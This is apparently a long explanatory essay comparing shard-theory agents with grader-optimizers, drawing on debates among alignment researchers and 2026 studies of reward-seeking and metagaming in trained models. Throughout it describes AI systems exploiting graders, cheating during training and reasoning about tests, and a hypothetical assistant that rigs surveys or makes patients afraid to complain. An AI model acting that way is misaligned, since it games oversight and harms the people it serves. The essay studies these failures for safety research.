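At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child checks each plan against a mental model of his mother and picks the highest-rated plan he can find. While he knows little about her, that plan is to do his homework. Then he learns more about how she judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her rates plans that put him near the gym slightly too high, and he starts to spend some of his work time there. By the time he is much smarter, his plans have nothing to do with school. He writes out her evaluation procedure as code and discovers that if he draws certain scribbles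 on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

Turner describes value-child's first day to persuade skeptical readers that such a mind could exist. The boy's friends meet him outside school and start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will keep games on his mind, so that he daydreams through math and learns less. His shard for working hard leads him to plan a way out. He asks one friend about problem 3 of the homework and begins to walk off. He is responding to a threat to something he cares about, without searching for the plan he would rate as the most hardworking.

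The story makes value-child easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that training would produce him. In the story, he ends up with exactly the values his mother chose, which no known training method guarantees.

### The optimizer's curse

The mother's small error about the gym teacher does harm because evaluation-child's search favors plans that she overrates. This is the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

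Suppose all the plans on a list are equally good and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated of 3 plans is overrated by 0.85, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. An agent that can take any of ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 plans to choose from, and the top-rated one would be overrated by about 9.3.

So far the curse costs the agent nothing but accuracy, because every plan on the list is equally good. It becomes dangerous when the most overrated plans are bad ones. Turner argues that a search through *all* plans will reach such plans, because some plans exploit the way the grader works. He considers an AI that is supposed to make diamonds and describes how three possible graders would fail:

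1. Humans with enhanced abilities think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them return a huge number.
2. A formula counts the diamonds in the AI's prediction of the world 100 years from now. The search would pick out plans about which the prediction is badly wrong, or find something that the formula mistakes for diamond.
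3. A diamond shard scores each plan by how strongly the shard fires. As with candy, some freak stimulus would make it fire harder than the real thing.

The third example shows that having shards doesn't by itself protect an agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one its shard responds to most. Choosing the highest-scoring of all possible options is called *argmax*. Turner objects both to argmax and to aiming at a grade, and an agent could do either without the other. Evaluation-child aimed at his mother's rating before he was clever enough to search widely, while an agent that only wanted diamonds might still search all plans for the one it predicts would produce the most diamonds.

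Bayesian discounting is the standard remedy for the curse, but it needs accurate beliefs about how values and errors are distributed. If those beliefs contain a large mistake, a very wide search will probably find that too. Developers could give the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious, but their test for suspicious plans would have to work on every plan, which is the original problem. They could also make the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but Turner thinks this stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These figures are his own judgments, not experimental results.

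He also notes that the problem doesn't get easier when the goal is simple. A superintelligent actor could use the same attacks on a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He takes this to suggest that the difficulty comes from the design, not from the complexity of human values.

One reader objected that Turner's argument proves too much. If a grader gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one specific way, and 0 to every other plan, an argmax agent would sit and chew gum. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim. He says nobody knows how to build an argmax agent that acts in the real world and finds a plan that does what people wanted but that they couldn't have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble from agents that aim at approval if they have only a few actions to choose from, but serious trouble if an "action" can be three paragraphs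 of English. Another commenter cites Go-playing programs as systems that people can align perfectly. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves, and none of them can tamper with the rules that decide who won.

### Why a reflective agent might not fool itself

Value-child can't escape the optimizer's curse entirely. Turner says that if he were choosing among three research projects and happened to be grumpy while thinking about the second, he might wrongly drop it. He doesn't expect to die from a mistake like that, since none of the three is likely to be a plan that exploits his judgment. A far more capable agent could consider many more plans, so it needs some other protection. Turner thinks it would protect itself, because an agent that can think about its own thinking has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it. For an agent that values diamonds, his argument goes as follows:

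1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it predicts they will lead to.
2. Deciding what to think about next is also a choice, and the agent can predict its consequences in the same way.
3. One thing it could do is imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence arguing for some plan. It predicts that it would end up convinced of something that produces few diamonds.
4. It could instead think about better ways to synthesize diamonds, which it predicts would lead to more of them.
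5. So it thinks about synthesis, and never works through the thoughts that would have fooled it.

Evaluation-child could make the same predictions but would draw the opposite conclusion, because a plan that fools his model of his mother is the kind of plan he is looking for.

AI safety researcher Vivek Hebbar put the idea more formally. Let U be what the agent ultimately wants and Eval its fallible way of estimating U. The agent can apply Eval to the plan "search very widely and take whatever scores highest on Eval". If Eval accounts for some of its own weaknesses, the agent will predict that this plan leads to something with a high Eval and a low U, and so give the plan a low score. Computer scientist Wei Dai objected that he doesn't know what his own U is, so it is unclear what his judgments are estimates of. Turner thinks people have no such hidden U, and that their shards guide how they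 think about evaluating plans, just as they guide everything else.

Dai noted that the more widely he searches for plans, the more likely he is to find an excellent and unusual one, but also a terrible one that looks excellent. He asked whether someone who searches widely enough becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner said no. He suggested that someone like Dai might be curious to see the plan he would rate highest out of all possible plans but wouldn't be eager to carry it out, whereas a grader-optimizer would want that plan more than any other.

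Another defender of the theory suggests that learning would discourage self-deception even without much reflection. For example, an agent trying to make a million dollars gains less from inspecting its own value function for weaknesses than from looking for work nearby, so training would gradually make such inspection rarer. A critic replies that this describes a dumb agent, since smart ones generate several plans and compare them.

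Turner's argument is persuasive for traps that the agent can recognize in advance, but weaker for ordinary mistakes. To avoid a set of plans, the agent needs some idea that its judgment fails there, and people often learn where their judgment fails only after it has failed. Turner imagines Soares making a related objection, that an AI that makes itself smarter will consider more options, which should bring the curse back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that leaves it deluded. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is less sure that wanting to avoid delusion is enough. He points out that if people could edit their own brains, several of them would probably not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

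### Ways to fool value-child

Turner admits that value-child can still make terrible decisions. He agreed with a commenter, tailcalled, that the boy could read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him work harder, and ask a friend to operate. Turner claims only that value-child will run into fewer such errors than evaluation-child, because the boy doesn't seek them out.

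Other people might look for them in his place. Turner expects that value-child would sometimes be fooled if someone who wanted him to work as little as possible controlled everything he saw. The assistant faces the same risk from users who fake distress to get faster service.

An agent can also deceive itself. Suppose a person has one shard for luxury goods and another for helping others. The luxury shard might favor buying a golden laptop and prompt the thought that the purchase stimulates the economy and so helps people. Because of that thought, the shard for helping others supports a purchase it would not otherwise have supported. This is motivated reasoning. Turner thinks it should disappear once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach a lasting bargain, but he gives no evidence that its shards would reach one.

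### Is grader-optimization self-defeating?

Turner also argues that grader-optimization is wasteful because the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the discussion, wrote that even an AI with bad goals should abandon grader-optimization once it thought about the design, because it works against the AI's own interests.

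Shah answered with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, which it receives from outside. It has no other standard by which the reward could be mistaken, so by its own standard it would gain nothing from giving up its pursuit of reward. Foster conceded that his point doesn't hold for agents in general. He had been picturing a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and can get them wrong.

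The agent's builders still have a conflict with it, because they wanted diamonds and it tries to maximize the evaluator's grade. Turner says he meant this conflict. Shah replies that people would have the same conflict with any agent whose values differ from theirs, including a shard-based one.

Shah also argues that a grader can be imperfect as long as the actor it faces can't exploit its errors. For example, a grader that badly misjudges bribes is safe to use with an actor that has no money. Shah thinks a good grader could examine the reasoning that led to a plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history, as well as the plan itself. It could also reject any plan that would make the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match.

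Turner thinks grading plans is hard even when nobody is attacking the grader. He imagines having to rate how kind a plan is without knowing how other copies of him are rating other plans. He might give a plan to volunteer at a soup kitchen a 20 or a 0.1. An actor that can predict these ratings will pick a plan that happens to be rated on a high scale. Foster adds that people would have to restrain a grader-optimizer for as long as it runs, and that the agent itself would have no desire to keep the restraint.

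By the end, Foster still thought agents like value-child were more promising, though not obviously so. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would currently prefer grader-optimizers for tasks where people don't yet know what they want. A grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps people decide between diamonds and sapphires, but a developer who wants an agent to value one of them has to choose which one before training it.

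### Where the definition draws the line

Another objection is that Turner's conclusion may be true by definition. Shah pointed out that in Turner's rough code for a diamond-valuing agent, the agent seems to propose changes to a plan only to raise the diamond shard's output. That sounds like an actor optimizing a grade, so Shah asked what would have to change to make the agent a grader-optimizer.

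Turner said he would replace the diamond shard with a shard that values the diamond shard's output. Shah then wrote out the two versions, both of which choose plans based on a prediction. One uses the world model to predict how many diamonds there will be, and the other uses it to predict what the diamond grader will return. Shah didn't think the second was obviously worse. If the grader could examine plans and give a low score to any that would later trick or replace it, the agent might make plenty of diamonds.

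Turner replied that the two agents would also propose different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different ideas, as well as scoring them differently, because each has spent years learning about different things. An agent that training had rewarded for raising the grader's output would know a lot about the grader and might easily think of studying its code. An agent rewarded for getting diamonds would be more likely to think about diamonds. Shah accepted this but noted that the agent's safety would then depend on its training history, which Turner's argument had left out. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line falls, and that he had relied on examples because he lacked a sufficient definition.

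AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offered a clearer way to draw it. He separates two claims about an agent:

- The agent does what its evaluator rates highly.
- The agent thinks about its evaluator and tries to get a high rating from it.

The first claim is close to a truism for people, who generally do what they feel motivated to do. The second describes a hedonist, who works out what would feel good and does it. Turner expected to find a disagreement in the comment but found none.

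If grader-optimization means the second claim, the concept is meaningful and most people are not grader-optimizers, but the critique applies to fewer agents. Suppose Turner's diamond agent considered a million changes at each step instead of five. Errors in the diamond shard's scores would have more influence on which change the agent chose, even though no part of the agent was trying to fool the shard. Only the agent's ability to foresee its own mistakes would limit the damage.

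### Do trained models come to pursue the score?

A model can cheat on a test during training without becoming a grader-optimizer. For instance, reinforcement could have strengthened a habit of editing test files but not given the model any interest in its score. To distinguish such a habit from grader-optimization, researchers need to know whether the model's behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

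*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The team came from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. Their *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that represents its grader and aims at the grader's judgments instead of the behavior its designers intended. Good behavior can't rule out reward-seeking. The paper cites a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture.

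The method is to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what their grader prefers and compare their behavior. For example, researchers could lead one copy to believe that its grader likes cautious answers and another that it likes bold ones. If the model is indifferent to its grader, the two copies should answer alike. Apollo Research reports that an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, was much less sensitive to the grader's preferences than the later model (24% compared with 40%). After Apollo trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward, its average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33% to 86%.

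These results count against a simple reading of the chisel comparison, in which reward shapes a model's values and then plays no further role, because attention to the grader increased with the amount of reinforcement learning. But a model could shift towards the grader's preferences without having the score as its main aim. It might follow those preferences because it takes them as evidence of what its developers want. The 86% figure is the closest to Turner's definition, but it comes from a model that researchers had trained to cheat.

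Models' written reasoning provides a second kind of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about the test or reward process around a task. They analyzed a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the capabilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before its safety training began. Metagaming in o3's reasoning increased during this stage. By the end, OpenAI reports, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

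A model that aims at its grade can also misjudge what the grader wants. OpenAI describes how a model might realize that it is taking an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. It would then follow the dangerous instructions to do well.

Safety training may reduce this tendency without removing it. One commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* suggested that capabilities training creates a drive towards reward, that safety training undoes or at least hides it, and that further capabilities training probably brings it back. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw reasoning about reward increase when a safety-trained model received more capabilities training, though they hadn't studied this in depth. In actual use, according to a reply in the same discussion, metagaming was confirmed in about 0.01%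 of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These rates are low, but they only include metagaming that appears in what the model writes.

Reasoning that mentions a grader is also weaker evidence of grade-seeking than reasoning that gives the grader as a reason to act. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehavior, separates the two. In one test, a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders and then makes a request. A second model reads the assistant's private reasoning and records whether the assistant mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Only giving the grader or the scoring as a reason suggests that the assistant is seeking a good grade, and even then the grade may be one reason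 among several.

So training can push models towards grader-optimization, and developers who want an agent like value-child will have to check that they haven't built evaluation-child by accident. If they succeed, they will have removed one possible cause of disaster, because the original assistant would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own forecasts of contentment. But it could still have reason to rig a survey. Its forecast would then be accurate, since people would in fact report being content, and those reports are what it cares about.

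## Whether a wrong concept of care is amplified when care does the steering

Turner's warnings about grader-optimizers don't cover an assistant that rigs a survey because it wants people to report being content. He and Shah disagreed about how dangerous wrong values like this one are. Most of their examples concern an imaginary AI whose developers want it to value diamonds, since people can usually agree on what counts as a diamond.

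### Turner's argument

Turner says that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". A diamond shard uses the agent's world model and planner to get diamonds, and nothing in the agent is trying to get a high reading from the shard. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A small error in a value usually leads to disaster through a search that treats the value's output as a score and looks for whatever raises it most.
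2. Like value-child, a shard agent has no reason to run such a search.
3. So its values don't have to be right about every plan it could imagine. They only have to lead to good decisions in the situations it actually meets.

Turner illustrates this with two students who both care about doing well at school. One cares slightly more about grades and practices test-taking tricks before a physics exam. The other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book that isn't on the syllabus. Both will probably get good grades and learn a lot. He also imagines having a shard that takes over all his decisions whenever he sees one particular QR code and otherwise does nothing. His life would probably turn out much the same, even though the flaw sounds terrible.

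The QR code affects when Turner's other values guide his decisions, but not what those values are about. The example of the students is closer to the assistant's problem, because grades are to learning roughly as reported contentment is to welfare. The student who likes grades still learns physics because she has few other ways to get good grades. If she cared only about grades and could edit the school's records, she might stop studying.

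### Shah's reply

Shah starts from what an AI has to do to be useful:

1. A useful AI must find rare plans, however it thinks. For example, hardly any sequence of actions builds a working factory.
2. What it looks for in a plan depends on information about good outcomes that people supplied during training.
3. Some of this information may come through slightly wrong, so that the AI looks for plans with a slightly different result.
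4. Searching hard for a slightly different result leads to bad outcomes, because value is fragile.

This failure shows up as tricking the grader in an agent that wants a high grade, and as having the wrong values in an agent with values of its own. Shah's example is "almost-value-child", whose mother wanted him to work hard and behave well. He learned to value challenging things that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without deceiving himself or his mother.

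Turner answered that an agent doesn't need perfect values. As with the candy shard, weakening one of a diamond shard's rules wouldn't lead to a universe without diamonds. Shah agreed, but said he meant a different kind of error. If the developers once mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, the AI may acquire a shard that favors plans for producing pictures. Or suppose they reward thoughts about "pretty, transparent rocks", which lead to diamonds during training but much later lead the AI to cover the universe in clear quartz.

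Turner had also written that value shards are "the things which optimize hard". Shah thinks this is why a wrong shard is dangerous. If the shard directs the agent's planning ability, a shard for pictures directs all of that ability towards pictures.

Shah is right about this. Turner's argument covers only mistakes by the standard of the agent's own values, and by that standard the quartz-making AI has made no mistake. Turner says that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone if it valued something like paperclips, didn't care about people and optimized the whole future hard. Shah thinks an AI with his own present values would do about as well as one with the values he would hold after long reflection, so he doesn't claim that every imperfection is fatal. The two disagree about which errors are dangerous and how easily developers can avoid them.

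The weakest part of Shah's argument is the appeal to fragility, because the damage from a small error depends on the type of error and the strength of the search. Turner complained that talk of "selection" was too vague and asked for a step-by-step account of what goes wrong inside the agent. Foster objected more specifically that an agent with slightly wrong values is no more drawn to plans people would hate than to plans they would love, as long as both serve its values equally well. He said such an agent has no reason to widen the gap between its values and people's.

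Shah replied that a grader-optimizer is equally indifferent to the gap between grades and diamonds. Indifference is safe only if the plans that best serve the AI's values are also good for people. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for ways their tastes differ from those of a parent who likes latte, and the answer is plainly no. But he granted that an AI that valued paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people, because people who want other things are in its way. The assistant falls between these cases. A kind reply serves both its concept of care and the user's welfare, but some of the plans that raise reports most across a whole population do serious harm.

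### How an agent decides and how it got its values

Foster thought Shah was conflating how an agent makes decisions with how its developers got it to make them that way. Turner's criticism of grader-optimizers is about how they make decisions. Any design can end up with the wrong values. A grader-optimizer's developers, for example, might train the wrong grader or an actor that wants something other than grades.

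Foster then compared what each design requires. Developers who want an agent that values diamonds must make its decisions depend on whether it expects diamonds. Developers who want a grader-optimizer must make its decisions depend on the grade and also find a grader that it can't exploit. Foster saw no reason "diamond" would be harder for an AI to learn than "the grader", so the need for an unexploitable grader counts against the grader-optimizer.

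Shah accepted this as a good rule of thumb but thinks both problems arise because people can't judge an AI's plans accurately. Developers who can't tell that a plan only puts a picture in front of a camera will reward it and so train an AI that values pictures. If they can tell, they already have a grader that is hard to fool. Shah admitted that this argument is loose. Perhaps an 80% solution to judging plans would be enough to instill the right values, while a safe grader-optimizer would need one better than 99%.

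Turner is counting on a difference of this sort. He grants that developers may have to reward an agent very carefully in the situations it meets, until it is smart enough to steer its own training. But that is a limited number of events, whereas a grader has to correctly evaluate every plan a powerful actor might think of. Still, when he summarized the dispute, he rated instilling the intended values as moderate to hard and guessed that Shah would call it hard. He expected both of them to say that getting good results would be hard even after the values were instilled.

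Foster's distinction is sound, and a good reason to prefer value-child to evaluation-child when the training problems are equal. It doesn't help the assistant, whose training has already gone wrong. Careful rewards might not have prevented the error either. If people's reports matched their welfare in every case the contractors rated, even perfect ratings would have fit both concepts equally well.

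### Where a wrong concept comes from

In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objects to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. In the proposal, a model that has already learned to imitate people performs a series of tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning simulated chess games, and solving real-world mazes. At the end of each task, the model gets to be near a diamond and receives a reward.

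Soares expects this training to give the AI a mix of goals that correlated with the intended one. The AI might come to like glittering objects, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Tasks hard enough to teach it to think would add other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Soares thinks whatever best satisfies this mix probably isn't diamond, so a powerful AI would fill the universe with something else.

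Turner asks why these values would replace the love of diamonds instead of adding to it. If the AI also has a strong diamond shard, that shard will push against any plan that leads to no diamonds. He agrees that the diamond shard might not form properly and calls this one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he regards it as a research question and thinks fairly simple measures could solve it.

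Alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a more detailed account of how the shard might fail to form. Turner had suggested that an AI rewarded for 99% of cut gems but only 90% of uncut ones would merely come to prefer cut gems a little. Wentworth replied that forgetting to reward good behavior is usually harmless, but rewarding bad behavior is dangerous. Each time a convincing fake earns a reward, training strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds relative to the shard for diamonds. Something similar happened in an early experiment on learning from human feedback, where a simulated robot learned to hold its grabber in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

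The number of such errors that training can tolerate depends on how fast the wrong shard grows. Wentworth first suggested that its weight grows exponentially with the number of cases it gets right, while Turner leaned towards something closer to proportional growth. Suppose each rewarded fake makes the wrong shard 10% stronger relative to the right one. After 50 fakes, the wrong shard has grown about 117-fold. If each fake instead adds a tenth of the original weight, the wrong shard has grown only sixfold. Neither had measurements. Wentworth later said his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because training can favor a stand-in over the real thing in many other ways.

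Pope expects an agent to end up with both shards, and with many others that respond to slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. This is the most hopeful possibility so far for the assistant, which might care about what people report and also about their health, their tone of voice and whether they come back for more help. A plan to rig a survey would then satisfy one shard but not the rest. Wentworth answers that imperfect stand-ins tend to fail together. A drug that made patients say they were content would probably also calm their voices and bring them back for more. Several concepts of care would protect people best if at least one responded to something that such a drug makes worse, such as patients' ability to run their own lives.

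Below Soares's critique, commenters debated whether human evolution supports it. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people came to want things that used to go along with having them, such as sex and the safety of their children. One commenter asked whether people therefore stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful. Another replied that to some extent they do, since people with more education and income have fewer children, contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and some people keep pets instead of having babies. Someone also commented that hardly anyone in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education.

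Small shortfalls in births compound. If women have 1.5 children on average, and replacement takes about 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, a generation is about 3% of the original size. This example supports Soares on how the failure happens, since new technology gave people ways to get the correlates without the goal. But it supports Turner on how quickly and completely the failure happens, because most people still want children even though natural selection has no developer to notice problems and correct them.

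Another commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* proposed training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, seeing how close each came to valuing diamonds, and using the results to design the next batch. Researchers could also delete some shards, or freeze them while training the others. The commenter worried that the agents that seemed best might only be better at deceiving researchers, who would therefore need reliable ways to look inside them.

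### Pink diamonds, bacteria and impurities

Turner uses fanatics for pink and white diamonds to argue that some differences between values stay small. Someone who simply wanted diamonds would be happy with what either fanatic made, but the pink fanatic might find nothing to like in a universe of white ones, so whether a difference stays small depends on what the person judging the result wants. Two assistants that cared about people's welfare but gave slightly different weights to comfort and freedom might be like the two fanatics. An assistant that cares about reports is more like the AI that makes pictures of diamonds.

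In another of Turner's examples, the circuit that recognizes diamonds also fires very strongly at plans for diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. An AI that knew about this quirk could predict that growing the bacteria wouldn't lead to diamonds, so it wouldn't pursue the plan. It can correct the quirk because it also knows what diamonds are and cares about getting them. The assistant knows what welfare is too, and could probably explain how it differs from reported contentment. But if it cares only about the reports, this knowledge gives it no reason to change its plans.

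Shah's example of impure diamonds is harder to classify. An AI that values diamonds runs so many factories that even a 0.001% gain in efficiency matters. It thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. The AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it has to work out where its concept ends. Shah says one could describe its search for efficiency as an implicit search for errors in its concept of diamond.

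Foster replied that the AI's wish for diamonds guides all its thinking here, including its thinking about its own concept. It could look for savings that don't raise the question. It could also decide that 99.9% purity is acceptable, but only after making sure it won't keep lowering the standard. Otherwise, a hundred savings that each lowered purity by a tenth of a percentage point would bring it down to 89.9%. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would accept impurities of roughly the same order of magnitude as those in the stones it learned from.

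Foster's answer explains how an AI might stop its concept of care from drifting, but it doesn't correct a concept that was wrong to begin with. The same caution would preserve the mistake. For example, the assistant might refuse to count a box that a hurried patient ticked without reading, because that isn't a real report of contentment. It could become strict about what counts as a report and still ignore whether the patient is well.

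### Three errors in the assistant's care value

The assistant's care value could be wrong in at least three ways, and greater planning ability affects each of them differently.

The care value might fail to activate in some situations, such as when the assistant designs chemical plants. A more capable assistant will design larger plants and find more ways to cut costs, including some that endanger the neighbors. The harm can grow a great deal, but the care value doesn't cause it. The assistant is acting on other values, which leave out the neighbors' safety.

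Greater ability could also help the assistant close this gap. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, then when he is away from the house he will choose to avoid it and try to get rid of the trait. The assistant might likewise realize, while talking to someone who lives near a plant, that it tends to forget neighbors when it designs plants. It could then add a safety check to its design routine, but only if it understood its own habits and its care value was active when it planned its future work.

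The care value might instead respond to the right thing but be too weak. In Chan's toy model, a care value that outputs 0 against a rival's 1 wins about 27% of the time. Suppose a project involves ten independent choices of this kind. If one win is enough to stop a harmful project, the care value will stop it about 96% of the time. If protecting people requires it to win all ten, the chance is about two in a million. More capable assistants will take on longer projects, so a weak care value could become more effective or almost useless, depending on whether it needs one win or all of them. In either case, the care value itself never pushes the assistant towards hurting anyone.

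The error that worries Shah is a care value that responds to the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital asks the assistant to cut costs, and it drafts a plan to close a ward. It predicts that patients will report being less content, so its care value prompts it to look for a change to the plan. Suppose three changes would each bring reports back to their old level:

| Change to the plan | Cost | Effect on patients |
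|---|---|---|
| Keep the ward open part of the week | 100 | They get the care they need |
| Send nurses to patients' homes | 60 | They get most of the care they need |
| Let patients believe that complaints delay treatment | 2 | They go without care and are afraid to say so |

An assistant with little imagination might think only of keeping the ward open part-time. A better planner would think of all three remedies. Its care value would lead it to look for a remedy, and its wish to save money would lead it to choose the threat, which is the cheapest. The patients would be worse off than if the assistant had been less clever, even though it never looked for the highest possible level of reported contentment.

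So an agent can amplify a wrong concept of care without maximizing it. Turner is right here that nothing in the agent is trying to fool the care value, but this doesn't help the patients, because the agent produces exactly what that value responds to. If the assistant cared about welfare, the same search for an easy remedy would lead it to send nurses, since that is the easiest change that gets patients most of the care they need.

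Other values might block the threat. A shard for honesty, for instance, would weigh against misleading patients about delays. But a more capable planner can think of remedies that none of these values weigh against, such as a truthful letter about staff shortages that leaves patients too embarrassed to complain. Whether the assistant thinks of such a letter depends on where its ideas come from.

### Where the plans come from

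People usually choose among a handful of plans, and Turner expects realistic agents to do the same. Considering two or three plans seems much safer than searching through all possible ones. Shah replies that we learn little from the number of plans until we know how the agent came up with them. Random plans would be useless, so the plans must already have been selected somehow, and most of the selection may have happened before the agent started comparing them.

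In Turner's rough code for a diamond-valuing agent, the agent considers five changes to its plan at a time. Suppose the assistant improves a plan this way 20 times, and one in ten of the changes that raise predicted contentment works by making it harder to complain. If the changes are independent and nothing else in the assistant blocks them, the chance that the finished plan contains no such change is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The assistant could therefore end up with a harmful plan after considering as few as 100 changes.

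Shah considers several reasons why a short list of plans might still be safe:

- The plans might closely resemble ones that people or AIs have already tried, so that everyone knows how they tend to turn out. He thinks this would make AI meaningfully safer for a while, but people will eventually want very new plans.
- The plans might come from a safe subset of all plans. Someone would then have to say what the subset is and why the agent would stay inside it.
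- The agent's values might have selected the plans. In that case, their safety depends on whether training instilled the right values.
- Nothing might have selected the plans very strongly. The agent would then probably not be very capable.

Turner's best answer is that training also shapes which plans an agent thinks of, as in his example of the activist and the businessman. An assistant that has spent its training helping people will mostly think of ways to help them, even if its care value responds to their reports. This should offer real protection on tasks that resemble its training. For example, it has comforted thousands of grieving users, and thinking of frightening one has never helped it do so.

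The protection should weaken as the tasks become less familiar. When the assistant runs a hospital, it can't rely on its old habits to decide how to close a ward, and it will have to work out what would keep reports high. An assistant built on a language model has also read a great deal about how organizations discourage complaints. Developers could try to keep such ideas from coming up, but they would have to preserve the general planning ability that makes the assistant useful. Foster agrees that a powerful agent must make highly optimized decisions to achieve very good outcomes, but he doesn't think it should make them by explicitly searching nearly all plans.

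### What contextual steering removes and what it leaves

Contextual steering gives the assistant no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its care value, so developers don't need to give it a concept of care that is right about every imaginable plan. A missing rule or a slightly different emphasis will often do little harm. This advantage isn't unique to shards. As one commenter told Turner, a grader that compared each plan with a billion stored examples could also lose a few of them and work about as well.

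Steering may also limit how far a wrong concept reaches. Wentworth points out that a person who likes coffee wants to drink some, not to fill the universe with it. He thinks this reflects what the preference is about and has nothing to do with shards. Turner thinks shards do explain it, because liking coffee is an influence that pulls him, in certain situations, towards a future in which he has drunk some. Whoever is right about the cause, the assistant's care rules are similarly narrow. They concern the user it is talking to and the people its current plan affects. None of them calls for creating more people who will report being content, so an assistant with only these rules has no obvious reason to remake the universe.

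But the scope of those rules grows with the assistant's job. If a government puts it in charge of a national health service, its current plan affects everyone in the country. It will then meet many cases in which patients' reports don't match their welfare, and it will be good at finding easy ways to improve the reports. Contextual steering doesn't correct the assistant's concept of care, and greater planning ability makes that concept more dangerous. Even if the assistant never searches for the future with the most reported contentment, it could leave patients across the country afraid to complain.

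## What satisficing is and whether shard agents do it

An agent can fail to maximize without having any standard of what is enough. So even if the assistant never looks for the future with the most reported contentment, it won't necessarily settle for enough.

### Simon's definition

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. He had set out the idea a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

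Simon's simplest replacement gives every outcome one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the *aspiration level*. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that he may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Two values may also be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less to him than the last.

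Satisficing makes the search much shorter. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 different sequences. In two such positions, Simon looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

He also extends the idea to people whose several values share no common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum level for each and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. This is the closest thing in Simon's paper to a person made of shards, although each value still has its own minimum level.

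Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In a very capable AI, this adjustment could undo the benefit of satisficing. If plans scoring 7 out of 10 were easy to find, the AI would aim for 8 and then 9, and would stop raising its standard only when better plans became hard to find.

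Simon's appendix also shows that a seller can arrive at an acceptance price by maximizing. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. This rule earns him $16,250 on average from the second day on, so on the first day he should refuse anything below $16,250. He is maximizing his expected price, though to an onlooker he would look like a man whose aspiration level falls as he gets discouraged. Similarly, an assistant that stops at a good draft of a reply may be satisficing, or it may be maximizing something that includes a penalty for time spent.

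### Four designs and one goal

Suppose a hospital asks the assistant to make sure that everyone is at least 7 out of 10 content. Given its concept of care, the assistant takes this to mean a survey in which every patient answers 7 or higher. It thinks of four plans:

| Plan | Chance that every answer is 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Hire more nurses | 91% |
| Hire more nurses and phone every patient weekly | 95% |
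| Let patients believe that complaints delay treatment | 97% |
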